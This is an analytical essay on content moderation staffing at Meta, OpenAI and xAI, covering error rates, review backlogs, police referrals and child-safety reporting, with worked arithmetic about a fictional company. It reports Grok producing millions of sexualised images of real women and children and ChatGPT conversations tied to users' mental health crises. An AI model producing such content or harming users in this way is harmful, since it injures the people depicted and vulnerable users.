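*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews with the Guardian in which employees described the change very differently. They spoke of "skeleton teams" and of software that misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. One person kept trying to reach certain teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

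Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90% of human reviewers' mistakes are on routine cases and 10% are on cases that need local knowledge or context. If software makes 20% fewer mistakes on the routine cases and 50% more on the others, total mistakes still fall by 13%. Employees who handle the difficult cases would see more mistakes even though the total fell. A company deciding which reviewers it can spare therefore needs the error rate for each harm area and language.

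Meta's regular statistics don't settle the matter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted in a quarter. That could still mean almost 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion pieces. The figure is also a share of everything posted, including content nobody would consider removing, so it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong.

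Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much harmful content people see. The results already depend on the people who label the content. Adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% after Meta changed how it trained reviewers. If the software that removes content and the software that measures what is left both miss the same kind of harm, that harm could grow without showing up in the figures for removals or views.

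AI review is attractive for a launch because a company can add more of it much faster than it can train people. Suppose software decides 90% of the fictional company's 6,000 daily deepfakes. The remaining 600 would take 30 hours at three minutes each, but they would probably be the hardest ones. At 12 minutes each, they would take 120 hours, and the team would have 380 hours of daily work and 360 hours of capacity. The daily shortfall would fall from 200 hours to 20. If the company had meanwhile dismissed half of its reviewers, the shortfall would be 200 hours again.

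### Harm that nobody was looking for

The public evidence about AI companies consists mostly of individual incidents, many of which had little to do with a shortage of reviewers. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, and the warning came from outside the company. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, according to the New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

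Additional reviewers would have made no difference here, because no software was sending them these conversations, and an index rule had nothing to rank for the same reason. OpenAI instead learned the scale of the problem from a statistical sample of conversations, which it analysed after August 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven of them, enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure it precisely.

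When a company starts looking for a harm, it needs people to review the cases it finds. More than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. If software sent 1% of them to a reviewer and each case took 15 minutes, the company would need 2,500 hours of review a week, or 83 reviewers working 30 productive hours each. At 0.1%, it would need about eight. Whether the team is short of staff therefore depends on how the detector is set, and a company that switches on a new detector during a launch may create a second surge of cases.

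User reports can also go unanswered for reasons unrelated to staffing. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form to report 20 harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders. They got no reply to 19 of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A growing backlog could explain this, but so could a form that sends reports to the wrong place or a policy of not replying. All 20 reports came from one account, so a single fault could explain all 19 missing replies.

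### Changing the product instead of the rota

OpenAI tightened Sora 2's filters within about a week of launching the video app in autumn 2025. At first, users made clips of cartoon characters in Nazi uniforms and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shoplifting. Eight days later, people were complaining that the app refused almost everything, including public-domain characters such as Steamboat Willie, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. The dispute was mostly about copyright, so it isn't evidence that sexual deepfakes had overwhelmed OpenAI's reviewers. But it shows that a company can tighten a filter in less time than Facebook takes to train a new reviewer, which is at least 80 hours, or two working weeks.

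A better filter can greatly reduce review work. If the fictional company halved the share of unsafe videos that got past its filters, and all its deepfake cases came from those videos, daily cases would fall from 6,000 to 3,000. That would free 150 hours a day, the work of 25 reviewers. However, the filter would also refuse some users' harmless requests, which a review team's turnaround figures would not measure.

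Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is an example of a product that kept producing the harm. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. CCDH estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. In January, xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

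Reviewing three million images at three minutes each would take 150,000 hours, or 2,270 people working six productive hours a day for all 11 days. Nobody outside the company knows whether X's earlier staff cuts slowed its response, but no plausible reassignment of reviewers could have kept up with that volume. Only changing what Grok would generate could have stemmed it, and each day's delay added an average of 270,000 images.

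### Deciding when to call the police

A lack of reviewers doesn't explain the Tumbler Ridge case either. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's staff had read the attacker's account by June 2025, and some of them urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* reported that Canada's government summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa the following February. The argument was about when to refer an account to police, and a larger team applying the same rule could have reached the same decision.

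Lowering the threshold for referral does create work, however, and that work falls on the most experienced people. OpenAI now says a case can qualify even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. Between July and September 2026, the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

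The total is also a poor measure of workload. If investigators spend four hours on each case they consider for referral and refer one in ten, 200 referrals mean 2,000 cases and 8,000 hours, or about 20 investigators working full time for the quarter. If they refer one in a hundred, the same number of referrals requires about 200 investigators.

OpenAI answers doubts about its approach by saying that referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and that police, families and mental health professionals have authority and context that an AI company lacks. In support, it linked to news reports about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only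 what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Two examples out of more than 200 can't show how often a referral prevents violence. If the lawyer is right, the Brazilian case also suggests that a quick referral can leave police without the context they need.

### Too few reviewers, or too late a warning

The most direct public claim that an AI company lacks reviewers comes from the Pulitzer Center's 2026 investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. It describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI has written that "a small team" reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others.

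A small team can be enough if software sends it few cases, but even a large team can act too late if the delays occur before or after review. Suppose a conversation turns dangerous at noon. Software flags it at six in the evening, a reviewer opens it at eight, and a manager decides at ten the next morning whether to call the police. The case waited for a reviewer for only two of those 22 hours. Doubling the team would save two hours at most, while a faster detector could save six and a manager on call overnight could save most of the remaining fourteen. If the case had instead waited three days for a reviewer, hiring or reassigning people would be the obvious remedy.

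A company can find out which problem it has by recording, for every serious case, when the dangerous message was sent, when software flagged it, when a reviewer opened it and when someone made the decision. Averages are not enough, because a few cases left unopened over a weekend may matter more than everything else in the queue.

Hundreds of contractors read chats to improve OpenAI's models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. To serve as surge staff, they would still need training in judging threats and permission to see who the user is and what else that person has written.

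### Sending the work downstream

A company can also clear its own review queue by passing work to another organization. American platforms report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC through its CyberTipline. Meta's apps alone sent over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. More than 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, including cases where an adult was trying to meet a child or a child appeared to be in imminent danger. At five minutes per report, NCMEC would need about 390 people working six hours a day, seven days a week, just to read Meta's reports.

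Reports linked to generative AI have grown faster than anything else described here. NCMEC counted 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in the first half of 2025. Many of these reports don't establish what part AI played, so the increase doesn't measure how many abuse images AI has made. Amazon, for example, filed a very large number after finding known abuse images in material it had gathered to train AI models. Those images may be old and may have nothing to do with any chatbot user, but someone still has to separate these reports from ones where a child needs help now.

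*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), a Stanford study, draws on interviews with people at platforms, at NCMEC and in law enforcement to examine how that sorting works. Police officers said they had far more reports than they could investigate and too little information to choose between them. Two reports can look much the same when one concerns a picture that people are sharing as a tasteless joke and the other would lead to a child who is still being abused. Platforms often leave out details that would tell them apart.

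Automation can make this worse because American court rulings may prevent NCMEC and the police from opening a file without a warrant if nobody at the platform has looked at it. Letting software submit the report saves a reviewer a few minutes and improves the company's turnaround figure, but an officer may then need much longer to get permission to see the image, leaving the child waiting longer.

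Having people view every file would be slow and would expose reviewers to far more abuse material. A company short of staff could reserve human review for the reports most likely to involve a child in current danger. At the fictional company's 12 minutes per case, reviewing all 15,079 of Anthropic's reports from the first half of 2026 would take about 3,000 hours. Reviewing only the 193 about grooming, imminent risk and similar matters would take about 39 hours. The plan's weakness is that it relies on software to pick out the right 193, and a known image can also be the first sign that someone is abusing a child.

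### What companies don't publish

Meta's summary for the first half of 2026 covers how often people see harmful content, how much Meta removes by mistake and how many reports it sends to NCMEC. It doesn't give the backlog, turnaround time or number of reviewers for any harm area. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but has not listed what it will measure. No large platform or AI company appears to publish how many reviewers it moved during a surge, where they came from, or what happened to the cases they left behind.

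The EU's Digital Services Act closes part of this gap. It requires online platforms to publish the median time they take to act on reports of illegal content, and the largest platforms must also report how many human moderators they have for each EU language. But a company can keep its median low during an overload by reviewing the newest cases first and leaving older ones waiting. The moderator counts also don't show whether a company moved half of its fraud reviewers to deepfakes.

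A more useful disclosure would be one table showing, for each harm area, the hours of work that arrived each week, the hours reviewers spent, the backlog, the age of the oldest open case, the number of cases closed without review, and the number of reviewers who moved in or out. The company needs these figures anyway to decide whom to move.

One reasonable objection to publishing these backlogs is that a fraudster who learns that nobody is reading fraud reports will open more accounts. But that information is useful only while the queue is neglected, and a report that appears months later would mostly describe queues that the company has since restaffed. OpenAI's first safety report will cover July to December 2026 and appear in early 2027, which leaves at least a short delay. If a queue is still so neglected by then that publishing its backlog would be dangerous, restaffing it is more urgent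 than deciding whether to publish.
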